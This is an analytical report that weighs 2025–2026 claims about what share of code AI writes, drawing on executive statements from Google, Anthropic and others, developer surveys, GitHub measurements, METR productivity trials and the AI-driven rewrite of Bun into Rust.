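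Ronacher was describing one new component, and his number was an estimate, which he qualified with "probably". He wrote that agents easily produce systems that appear to work but behave unpredictably when they run, and that his agent didn't fully understand code that does several things at once. For example, two parts of such a program might both read a balance of $100 and both approve a payment of $80, leaving the customer $60 overdrawn. This happens only with unlucky timing, so the program can pass its tests for weeks. Ronacher thought someone has to catch the agent's bad decisions early, or the system can't run reliably later.

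By February 2026, Ronacher was more worried. He wrote in *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) that more and more people were telling him they no longer knew what was in their own code. People mostly lose track of code they didn't write, so these complaints are weak evidence that AI had also come to write a very large share of other teams' code.

### Google's figures

Google has given the longest series of company-wide figures. In October 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI wrote over 25% of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives later figures of around 30% in 2025, then 50% that fall and 75% in April 2026.

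The 30% probably came from Google's editor telemetry, which gave 28.7% for March 2025, or 70.6% if pasted text was excluded. Switching to a formula that excludes pasted text could therefore have produced most of the rise to 75%. Nothing indicates that Google made that switch, and agents improved so much over the period that a large real increase is easy to believe. But Pichai didn't say how the percentages were calculated, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of the increase was real.

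In a June 2025 podcast interview, Pichai spoke of code that "uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is". In April 2026 he instead spoke of new code that AI had generated and engineers had approved. Engineers normally approve code just before it is merged, so the later figure probably leaves out the agents' discarded attempts. Pichai also called the work "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported the figures but described the timeline as "pretty impossible to fact-check".

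Some Google engineers were less impressed with the tools than their managers were. 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on a story by the US site 404 Media, said many of them disputed how useful the tools were in practice. Even if they are right, the 75% figure could be accurate, since engineers can think poorly of a tool that writes most of their code. But their complaints suggest that the figure reflects what management wanted as well as what engineers would have chosen.

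In October 2026, Pichai stopped giving a percentage. When the host of the Big Technology Podcast asked him to update the old 25% figure, he called the number "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code Google touches. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported that Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

"Influences" is a much weaker word than "writes". If an engineer asks a chatbot how to sort a list and then types the code, AI has influenced every line without writing any. Pichai's answer therefore doesn't show whether Google has passed 90%. The share of its code that AI didn't write halved from 50% in the fall of 2025 to 25% in April 2026. If it had halved again by October, AI would have been writing about 87%, but that's only an extrapolation from two announcements.

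Pichai gave a figure for rollbacks instead of the share of code written by AI. Developers roll back a change when they remove it after merging, usually because it broke something. According to *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026), Pichai said that rollbacks had fallen by a third in the four weeks since Google launched a new model, Gemini 4 Argon. *谷歌CEO最新访谈* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article on the same interview, also reports that the rollback rate fell, and adds that code "sales" rose by 30%, presumably a mistranslation of the amount of code submitted.

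If Google's developers submitted 30% more changes and the number of rollbacks fell by a third, the rollback rate fell by almost half. If instead the rate fell by a third, the number of rollbacks fell by only 13%. Four weeks is a short time to judge by, because some faults take months to appear.

### Microsoft, Meta and Snap

In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share of code written by AI at the company at up to 30%. ITPro later reported this as 30% of the company's code, which can't be true of all the code Microsoft owns, because much of it is decades old and Copilot had existed for less than four years. The figure makes more sense for code that Microsoft was adding at the time.

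It's also too old to help much in judging a statement from November 2026, because it dates from when "AI-written" still mostly meant code completion. In September 2026, a Microsoft engineer said that typing code was over. One engineer can't speak for all of Microsoft, but someone whose team still typed 70% of its code probably wouldn't say that.

Meta set a target for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed. Semafor described this as Meta aiming for "similar levels" to Google's 75%, but Meta could meet its target with a lower company-wide share. If all its engineers produced equal amounts of code, 65% of them used AI for just over three-quarters of theirs, and the rest used none, the share would be about 49%. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reported an actual share of 65% of new code.

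Targets also affect the numbers. An engineer whose manager tracks AI use on a dashboard has a reason to ask an agent for a one-word change that would be quicker to type. AI did write the change, but the percentage no longer shows how much help the engineer needed.

### Anthropic's 90% and Cherny's 100%

The best-known company-wide 90% figure is Anthropic's, although Amodei limited it to "many teams" when Benioff questioned him in October 2025. Headlines soon omitted that qualification. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* applied the figure to the whole company, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) raised it to "over 90%".

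Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development, made a stronger claim, but only about his own code. According to Tech Newsday, Claude wrote every line he shipped in December 2025. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late January he hadn't written any code for more than two months. The article opens by saying that engineers at Anthropic no longer write the code for their products, but a spokesperson reportedly gave a company-wide range of 70% to 90%.

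Cherny's 100% is easier to believe than many lower figures because he only had to remember whether he had typed any code since November. Another Anthropic employee, whom Anthropic quoted anonymously in 2026, had gone about five months without writing code.

Cherny is not a typical engineer, though. He leads the product he is describing, knows its strengths better than almost anyone and can have its faults fixed. He also has a strong incentive to use it for work that another engineer would do by hand.

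### What Redwood Research compared

Redwood Research's examination of the 90% figure is useful mainly because Redwood defined "code" carefully. It asked whether Amodei's forecast had come true at Anthropic, a reading it considered charitable because he could have meant all professional programming. It then had to decide which code at an AI company should count.

The AI-written share of code is harder to measure at a company that trains AI models than at a bank. A model in training may write answers to huge numbers of programming exercises, most of which no engineer will ever use. If those counted, the share could be close to 100% even if every engineer typed all of their own code. Redwood left these answers out, along with code better described as training data.

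Redwood counted code from the sort of work that employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done. If an engineer asked Claude to build a web page for viewing the results of an experiment, Redwood would count the page even if nobody would have bothered to build it by hand. It would also count a practice environment for training models if Claude developed it much as an employee might have. It would not count such environments if an AI system generated thousands of them automatically.

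Redwood mainly measured merged code, meaning code that had gone into a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy. Its estimate of about 50% for the whole company uses that measure. Redwood would ideally have included some unmerged code, such as code for valuable experiments, but thought that would be hard to measure.

The broad count included any code that was useful at all, even a script that someone ran once. Such scripts can raise the share a lot. If a company merges 10,000 lines, half of them AI-written, and its engineers also have AI write 20,000 lines of single-use scripts, AI has written 25,000 of 30,000 lines, or 83%. Redwood gave no such totals for Anthropic, but these scripts help explain why its broad estimate was closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood accepted that people could reasonably use the broad count if they made clear that they were using it,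 but Amodei hadn't made that clear.

Redwood concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in his offhand statements, even about a simple percentage, noting that he had an interest in the forecast looking correct and in AI progress looking fast. It was more willing to believe precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model and its tests, because the company has more ways of catching errors in those. Redwood wrote that if Anthropic thought the share was important, it should publish the number and explain what it had counted.

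Anthropic did so about eight months later, in a report rather than a system card. According to the report, the leadership's estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80% for May 2026 covers only lines merged to production. Redwood had drawn almost exactly the same distinction from outside the company. Anthropic also reports that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. Amodei was therefore predicting a very steep rise when he made his forecast the following month.

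The choice of definition also mattered less by 2026. Redwood's estimates for merged code and for all useful code were perhaps 30 or 40 percentage points apart in October 2025, while Anthropic's two figures were about 10 points apart in 2026. As agents write more of the production code, counting scripts raises the total less. If people at Entire type almost nothing, as Dohmke says, including or excluding scripts should hardly change his figure, although how edited lines are counted still could.

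### The start-ups most like Entire

Entire is more comparable to the start-ups funded by Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies, than to Google or Anthropic, which are much larger. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said that AI had written at least 95% of the code in roughly a quarter of the start-ups it funded in winter 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Like Entire, these companies were small and had little or no old code to maintain.

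Tan was describing companies from well over a year before Dohmke's interview, when agents were much weaker. If a quarter of those start-ups had already reached 95%, Dohmke's description of his own teams is not unusual for late 2026. But about three-quarters of the group had not reached it, even though they were young companies that could readily use the newest tools. Y Combinator profits when investors think its start-ups can build products cheaply. The founders who told Tan "95%" had also probably not counted lines of code.

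Larger companies have teams like this too. Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, has teams whose engineers write no code themselves. In spring 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put the share of code written by AI at 80%. Google's figure from around the same time was 75%, and Anthropic's was more than 80%.

The table lists the main statements by whose code they cover, starting with individuals.

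| Whose code | Who gave the figure | Date | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Cherny's own | Cherny | January 2026 | 100% |
| One new component | Ronacher | September 2025 | "Probably north of 90%" |
| Dohmke's teams | Dohmke | November 2026 | Over 90%, with almost no typing |
| Some teams at Atlassian | Atlassian | 2026 | Engineers write no lines |
| "Many teams" at Anthropic | Amodei | October 2025 | 90% |
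| A quarter of Y Combinator's winter 2025 start-ups | Tan | 2025 | 95% or more |
| All merged code at Anthropic | Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| OpenAI | Brockman | Spring 2026 | 80% |
| New code at Google | Pichai | April 2026 | 75% |
| New code at Snap | Snap | 2026 | 65% |
| Microsoft | Nadella | April 2025 | Up to 30% |

The only company-wide figures that clearly reach 90% are the leadership estimates at Anthropic that include scripts. The other figures of 90% or more are for a person, a component, some teams or a selected group of start-ups. This is partly to be expected, because an average over thousands of engineers includes people who maintain old systems or dislike agents, while someone choosing an example can pick the team with the highest share.

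### How much the agreement is worth

The reports probably aren't all invented. These people are describing work they can observe, and several would look foolish if their colleagues knew the figure was far off. Ronacher doesn't sell a coding model, yet he gave much the same number for his component as Amodei gave for many of Anthropic's teams, and he gave it while complaining about the agent's output.

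Still, these dozen similar statements are not independent measurements. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell AI that writes code, so reporting a high share also advertises their products. Their employees often use the company's own tools partly to test them and to learn how to use them well. Redwood noted that this can raise the share of code written by AI without making engineers much more productive, and the same applies to Entire.

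Companies haven't always published the highest number available, despite their commercial interest in doing so. Anthropic published "more than 80%" when its leaders were saying 90%, and explained why its count was probably too low. That makes its figure the most credible of the company-wide ones. Pichai could presumably have given a number above 75% in October but talked about rollbacks instead, although a company has less reason to publicise 85% when a rival's engineers are saying 100%.

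Selection is a bigger problem than exaggeration. Suppose that AI's average share of the code across 1,000 teams is 50%, and that 40 of those teams are above 95%. Journalists could interview only those 40, get a true answer from each, and still mislead readers about the other 960. A team that writes half its code by hand has little reason to announce it, and few conferences would invite its manager to speak.

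Dohmke's claim about his own teams therefore fits what comparable engineers and small teams report. The same reports are evidence against applying it to the whole industry, because even the companies that build the leading models mostly gave lower figures for all their code in spring 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) pointed out in October that Google's percentage covers Google's new code, and that the share across the industry has not been measured.

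## Surveys and measurements of public code

Most code is in private repositories, and few of their owners publish counts of AI-written code, so nobody knows what share of all new code AI writes. The main evidence on private code comes from surveys that ask developers at many companies for an estimate. Researchers can search public repositories for signs of AI use. Both methods give averages well below 90%, though the figures from mid-2026 are far higher than those from a year earlier.

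### LeadDev's survey of 400 engineers

LeadDev, which runs conferences for engineering managers, asked 400 engineers what proportion of their organisation's new code was made wholly or partly with AI tools. In the results, published on April 1, 2026, 52% of the engineers who could answer said 25% or less, and 4% said more than 75%.

At most 4% of these engineers could have worked at organisations where AI wrote 90% of the code. Even if every engineer had been at the top of their range, the average would have been 50%.

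Under LeadDev's question, a function would count even if AI had suggested one line of it and a person had typed the rest, so strict wording doesn't explain the low result. A likelier source of error is that the question was about the whole organisation, so engineers at large companies had to guess about most of their colleagues. The answers also date from March 2026 at the latest, and the share seems to have risen quickly after that.

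At companies with fewer than 10 engineers, 45% of respondents said that AI helped with more than half of the new code. LeadDev attributes the gap to the difference between greenfield work, where a team starts from nothing, and brownfield work, where it fits each change into an existing system. That seems plausible, but the 45% may be based on few answers. If 40 of the 400 engineers worked at such companies, it would represent 18 people. Most respondents at these companies put the share at half or less, so a team above 90% would have been unusual even among small companies.

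### Surveys that ask about use, and surveys that ask about share

Some of the largest developer surveys can't be used to test Dohmke's claim. In 2026 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked whether people used AI tools or agents at work, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*. A developer who asks a chatbot one question a week would answer yes, and so would one whose agents write all their code. The 2025 questions of DORA, Google's research programme on how teams deliver software, include how many AI models people use and how far they have customised them (DORA's *Survey Questions*). Those answers don't show what share of code AI writes either.

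The share of developers who use AI can be much higher than the share of code it writes. The *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* from DX, a company that measures software teams' productivity, found in early 2026 that 93% of developers used AI but that AI wrote only 27.4% of their code.

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 professional developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). They estimated that AI wrote 42% of the code they committed and expected that share to reach 65% by 2027. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* gave a share of 22% for the fourth quarter of 2025, based on a sample of 266 companies.

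Different definitions probably account for much of that gap. Sonar's question included code that AI had significantly assisted with, while DX counted only AI-generated code that developers merged without major rewrites. If an agent drafted a 100-line function and a developer reorganised most of it before merging, Sonar's respondents could count all 100 lines, while DX's would count none.

Developers in the DX survey who used AI daily said it wrote 24% of their merged code, but those who used it only monthly still said just over 20%. Many of the monthly users were probably guessing, because it's hard to see how a tool they used so rarely could have written a fifth of their code unless they saved their biggest jobs for it.

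*State of Web Dev AI*, a survey of 7,258 web developers, found that the average share of code generated by AI doubled from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. The organisers warned that developers who already use AI and care about it are more likely to answer a survey on it (quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, 2026). That bias probably makes both figures too high, but it can't easily explain the doubling unless the 2026 survey attracted many more enthusiasts. The fastest-growing group was developers who said AI generated more than 75% of their code. According to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a commentary on the results, less experienced developers tended to report higher shares.

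### DX's jump to 52.7%

DX's quarterly figure for the share of code written by AI rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) put it at 52.7% across more than 500 organisations, including banks and retailers, with workforces ranging from fewer than 50 employees to over 10,000.

DX seems to have changed its method between reporting 27.4% and reporting 52.7% three months later. In *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), DX said it asked developers how much of their merged code they believed AI had written, and that it planned to compare their answers with automatic tracking. The July report describes the AI-written share as part of DX's telemetry, and gives 24% for late 2025 and 34% for early 2026, where DX had previously published 22% and 27.4%. DX therefore probably recalculated the earlier quarters with the new method, which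 makes 34% the fairer figure to compare with 52.7%.

An increase of almost 19 points in a quarter is still very fast, but it came later than the improvement in the tools. DX had expected a larger rise in early 2026 because the models released in November and December 2025 were much better than their predecessors. DX suggested that most teams hadn't yet changed how they worked. If so, a company's share depends on when its developers get used to agents as well as on how good the agents are.

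The 52.7% figure may be somewhat high for companies in general, because DX's customers pay to measure their developers' productivity and are likely to be more interested in AI than most companies. Individual teams could be well above or below their company's average, which DX's data can't show.

### Python functions up to the end of 2024

*Who is using AI to code?*, a classifier study published in *Science* in 2026, analysed over 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US. The data end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic first released Claude Code, so the study mostly measured completions and code copied from chatbots. The abstract nevertheless describes 29% as the current share, and the press release was headed *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*.

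The preprint, an earlier version of the study with slightly different numbers, compared six countries at the end of 2024:

| Country | AI-written share of Python functions |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

The researchers analysed all the US developers they could locate and a sample of 2,000 developers per quarter from each other country. China's figure is the least certain, because many Chinese developers use Gitee, a rival to GitHub. In the US, AI wrote 41% of new GitHub users' code and 28% of the longest-standing users' code.

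The classifier was probably less accurate on real commits than on its test functions. Its US estimate for 2020 was about 0%, which is reassuring because Copilot didn't exist yet and any functions labeled AI-written would have been false alarms. The study is good evidence for a baseline from before agents, but it can't show how much code AI writes in late 2026.

### Traces of agents in new and old projects

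In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) compared 12,794 projects that began after August 29, 2025, with 127,670 older ones. They looked for files that give instructions to agents, labels on commits, and pull requests from agents' accounts. In April 2026, they found at least one trace of agent use in 72% of the new projects and 26% of the older ones. Allowing for traces they had probably missed, they raised these estimates to 76% and 33%.

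A trace shows only that someone used an agent, or at least prepared to. The share of labelled commits is closer to what Dohmke described. Among projects with traces, the median share was about 30% for new projects and 10% for older ones. In the top quarter of new projects, at least about 75% of commits were labelled, compared with about 25% in the top quarter of older ones. Among new projects, shares above 80% were also more common than shares somewhat below that, so the group includes a cluster of teams that do nearly everything with agents.

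These new projects aren't a random sample of new software. To be included, each needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars, which are bookmarks from other GitHub users. A project that uses agents can reach 100 commits within weeks, so the threshold may favour such projects. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, built by developers who are keen on agents.

Labels are much rarer in the code that other software relies on most. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, August 2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind widely used packages. Nesbitt found labels on 4.13% of commits in the first half of 2026. The share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, but nearly all of that rise came before April. Most of these repositories had no labelled commits during the year.

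The choice of repositories affected the result far more than the choice of labels. The research firm RedMonk had found labels on under 1% of commits in 15 large projects, a selection biased towards the older programming language C. When Nesbitt searched for two more kinds of label in the same projects, the share rose by about half a percentage point. Applying RedMonk's narrower search to the 5,682 repositories raised the share by three percentage points.

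Nesbitt also had to remove false matches. Some developers credit human colleagues with the same "Assisted-By" line that others use for AI, so a simple search would have counted the programmer Daniel Stenberg as an AI tool.

### GitHub's count of pull requests

Unlike outside researchers, GitHub can also see private repositories. It published *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on activity on the site, on October 28. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, more than 40% of the total. In March the share was 17%, and the number was about a sixth of September's.

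These figures also give a rough estimate of how many pull requests were not attributed to agents. In March there were about 90 million, compared with about 18 million from agents. In September there were as many as 165 million. It's unlikely that people wrote nearly twice as many changes by hand within six months, while agents were improving. Some of the increase may come from new users. But developers can also have an agent write code on their own computer and then open the pull request themselves, and GitHub may not always detect the agent's involvement.

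Martin Woodward, a vice president at GitHub, gave a slightly higher figure that month. He said that agents had assisted with about half of the over 130 million pull requests developers were merging each month, according to TWiT's *The New Age of Software* (2026). The two figures are compatible, since an agent can help with a pull request that a person started. Neither figure measures the share of lines written by AI, and a pull request that an agent drafted may contain many human corrections by the time someone merges it.

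Outside trackers give lower and less stable numbers. *Agent Trends* (2026), which searches public pull requests for agents' labels, found them on 32.5% of its sample up to September 27 and 21% up to October 31. The drop probably reflects the sample or the labels, since developers are unlikely to have cut their agent use by a third in five weeks.

### Why the figures are below 90%

The dates of the figures explain part of their disagreement with Dohmke's statement, because the oldest figures describe tools that few developers still rely on.

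| Source | Period | What counts as AI's work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who is using AI to code?* | End of 2024 | Python functions in the US that a classifier attributes to AI | 29% |
| Sonar | October 2025 | Committed code that AI generated or significantly assisted | 42% |
| DX | October to December 2025 | Merged code without major human rewrites | 22% |
| LeadDev | By April 2026 | New code made at least partly with AI | 25% or less, according to 52% of engineers |
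| Robbes and colleagues | Up to April 2026 | Labelled commits in new projects with traces of agents | Median of about 30% |
| Nesbitt | January to June 2026 | Labelled commits in critical packages | 4.13% |
| DX | April to June 2026 | AI-written code, probably from telemetry | 52.7% |
| State of Web Dev AI, in beSpacific | 2026 | Web developers' own estimates | 56% |
| EconoTimes, from GitHub's figures | September 2026 | Pull requests that agents started | Over 40% |

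The commit counts are so low in large part because many commits made with agents aren't labelled. Robbes and colleagues found no labelled commits in 1,428 of 6,169 new projects with instruction files for agents. In Nesbitt's sample, 125 of the 353 repositories with such files had none. Maintainers who write instructions for an agent probably use it, though some may have added the files for outside contributors.

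The median commit without an AI label also grew, from 10 added lines in the older projects to 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues considered such an increase implausible for people typing by hand and concluded that agents probably wrote many of these commits.

The language of pull requests suggests the same thing. In a Mastodon post, hrbrmstr (2026) quoted a study that sorted GitHub pull requests into eight groups by vocabulary. One group, full of words typical of coding agents, first appeared in 2026 and soon made up 45% of the pull requests attributed to people. This is weaker evidence about the code, because a developer can write the code and ask an agent to describe it.

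Counting commits instead of lines lowers the share further, because agents' commits tend to be larger. In the older projects, the median labelled commit added 30 lines, three times the median for the rest. If every commit were the median size for its group, AI would have written 25% of the lines in a project where it made 10% of the commits.

Correcting for labels and size would narrow the gap between new projects and Dohmke's teams, perhaps by a lot, but is unlikely to close the gap for critical packages. If agents had written half of the commits to those packages, about nine in ten of the agents' commits would have to be unlabelled. Maintainers of critical packages have reasons to be slower to use agents, since a fault in one package can break thousands of other programs.

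Review rules also hold down the share of code that AI writes. LeadDev found that 57% of organisations required manual review of all AI-written code. If a team's reviewers can read 5,000 lines a week, the team can't merge more AI-written code than that without relaxing the rule, even if its agents can write 50,000 lines. This removes much of the benefit of using agents for everything and gives developers a reason to keep typing the changes that are quick to make. It doesn't cap the percentage directly, because all 5,000 lines could come from agents.

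### New companies and old code

Access to the tools doesn't explain the spread between small new companies and large old ones. In DX's data for early 2026, larger companies had higher adoption than smaller ones, although developers at the smaller ones saved more time. A large bank can buy every developer a licence within a month, but they will still have to work with its old payment system.

Robbes and colleagues provide the best evidence that the age of the code matters, because they compared new and old projects from the same organisations. They counted instruction files and similar traces:

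| Organisation | New projects with traces | Older projects with traces |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 63% of 52 | 31% of 934 |
| Amazon | 75% of 24 | 17% of 415 |
| Google | 44% of 9 | 11% of 626 |
| All projects in the study | 60% of 12,794 | 15% of 127,670 |

Microsoft and Amazon were about as likely as everyone else to use agents in a new project. If company size were the main obstacle, they should have been less likely to. But the numbers of new projects are small, and companies may choose to publish the ones that show off their AI tools.

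Entire is small, its code is new and its product is for agents, all of which go with high shares of AI-written code. Its closest public counterparts are new projects with agents' labels on at least three-quarters of their commits, which were already a sizeable group in April 2026. A share above 90% at such a company in November is believable. For companies in general, the evidence supports an average of roughly half in mid-2026, with small new companies often above that and teams that maintain old systems often far below it. The gap between small and large companies may have changed since LeadDev's survey, which came before the steepest part of the rise.

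Several series show that rise, though they start from very different levels. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found traces of agents in 15% to 19% of older projects in mid-October 2025. For roughly the same projects, the figure was 22% to 29% in *Agentic Much?* (2026), published in January, and 26% to 33% by April. The share of GitHub pull requests that came from agents more than doubled between March and September.

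DX's series had about 52 AI-written lines for every 100 human-written ones in early 2026 and 111 in the following quarter. If that ratio kept growing at the same rate, AI would write about 84% of the code at DX's customers in the last quarter of the year. This projection uses only two quarters of data, and growth will probably slow as more of the code that people still write comes from the oldest systems and the most cautious companies.

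## What a 90% share says about speed and quality

A team that types 10,000 lines of code a month can reach a 90% share while producing the same amount of code, more, or less. If its developers cut their typing to 1,000 lines and agents write 9,000, the team produces as much as before. If they keep typing 10,000 lines and agents add 90,000, it produces ten times as much. If they type only 500 lines and agents write 4,500, it produces half as much.

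Dohmke said that people on his teams type almost nothing, so they presumably type less than they used to, but the teams' total output could still be almost any size. If a team's typing falls to 1,000 lines a month, AI's share is 90% when agents write 9,000 lines and 99% when they write 99,000. Total output is ten times larger in the second case, though the shares differ by only nine percentage points.

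Lines are also a poor measure of how much a program does. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had a language model translate the coding agent Codex CLI from the programming language Rust into Python, and used public tests of coding agents to guide improvements to the translation. The original had 648,000 lines and the Python version had 41,000. Python usually needs fewer lines than Rust, and the two programs may not do exactly the same things. Still, a manager who counted lines would credit the Rust programmers with about 16 times the output for a broadly similar product.

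### How much faster the whole job can get

Suppose a job takes 40 hours, of which typing code takes 10, or 25%. If agents do all the typing and nothing else changes, the job takes 30 hours, so the developer works 40 ÷ 30 = 1.33 times as fast. No coding agent, however quick, can beat that without also shortening the other 30 hours. In general, if typing takes a fraction *p* of the working time, removing it speeds up the job by at most:

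1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up. Dohmke told Freethink he estimates that developers write code for two to four hours a day. In an eight-hour day, *p* is then between 25% and 50%, so the limit is between 1.33 and 2.

By the same calculation, whether AI writes 90% or 99% of the code matters very little for how fast Dohmke's teams work, at least if their total output stays the same. If the developer in the example still types a tenth of the code, typing takes one hour instead of ten and the job takes 31 hours, which is 1.29 times as fast. Eliminating the last hour of typing raises that only to 1.33.

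In practice, the other 30 hours do change. The developer has to write instructions for the agent and check its work. If that takes four hours, the job takes 34 hours and the speedup falls to 1.18 times. If it takes more than ten hours, the developer would have finished sooner by typing the code. But agents can also find the cause of a fault or set up a test environment. If they halve the other 30 hours, and checking takes no extra time, the job takes 15 hours and the developer is 2.67 times as fast.

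Anthropic's engineers reported a gain between these cases. According to O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, Anthropic surveyed 132 of them in late 2025, interviewed 53 and analysed 200,000 records of their work with Claude Code. The engineers reported being 50% more productive. If that gain came only from typing less code, they must have spent at least a third of their time typing before agents took over. If they spent less, Claude must have helped with other work too, or they overestimated the gain.

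### METR's trials

Developers can badly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 real tasks from projects they had known for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

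*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reported that the developers it studied took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80.

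The slowdown is out of date as a guide to late 2026 because the tools were far weaker than today's agents. The estimate was also uncertain at the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the developers knew their projects so well that they needed little help finding their way around. The developers' mistake about the time saved is the more lasting result. They were skilled people judging work they had just finished, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A manager's impression that agents have made a team much faster therefore deserves more caution than an impression that agents write most of its code, because the manager can see who writes the code but has to guess how long the work would have taken without agents.

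METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
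| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% saving makes a developer 1.22 times as fast, which is below the limit for someone who spends a quarter of their time typing. Both newer intervals include zero, so the results alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and that the true gain was larger than the trial found.

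Its reason is that developers held back the tasks for which AI was most useful. Between 30% and 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One said they avoided submitting any task that would take them 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take five hours each with or without AI, and the other takes 20 hours by hand or two with AI. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

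Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was running. Some developers also said they wrote different amounts of tests and documentation when they had AI, so the finished work wasn't always comparable.

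VibecodedThis overstates the problem in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* by writing that the second trial never happened. The trial took place but left out many of the people and tasks that matter most for a claim like Dohmke's. His engineers are the sort of developers who would turn down a trial that made them write half their code without AI.

METR is considering other designs, such as paying more for short, intensive trials or giving everyone the same fixed task. It could also have each participant use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop them from picking tasks. But even more enthusiasts might then refuse to take part, since they could end up without AI for the whole trial. This design would also need more participants for a precise result, because people differ so much in speed.

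According to VibecodedThis, technical workers told METR that in early 2026 AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. Work can become more valuable without getting faster, for instance if a developer uses the time saved to test three designs instead of one. But these are self-reports again, and METR's first trial is a good reason not to rely on them. The question was still open in November 2026, when Lorica discussed with the Mozilla engineer Chelsea Troy why more AI-generated code wasn't necessarily making people more productive (*The Real Impact of AI on the Developer Job Market*, 2026).

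### Two large rewrites

Some projects have gone far faster than any of these trials would suggest. The best documented is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the language Zig to Rust, mainly because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work.

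He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust's, and Claude wrote the conclusions down as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two more looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. At peak, about 64 copies were working at once and writing 1,300 lines a minute.

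None of the code worked at first. The compiler, which turns code into a program the computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed file by file. Then they ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. After 11 days in total, every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports, and Sumner merged the change.

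The old program had 535,496 lines, and the change added just over a million lines. At Anthropic's public prices, the AI would have cost about $165,000. When the agents made mistakes, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, so people typed almost none of a very large, widely used program. This is strong evidence that what Dohmke describes is possible for production code.

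Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the work by hand. One engineer using agents took 11 days, about a hundredth of the engineer time. A gain that large requires agents to do at least 99% of the work. That would be implausible for an ordinary job but not for a translation, because the developers had already settled what the program should do. Sumner's figure for the work by hand is only a guess, though, and the 11 days don't include work after the merge. Eight weeks later, the new version was still available only as a preview.

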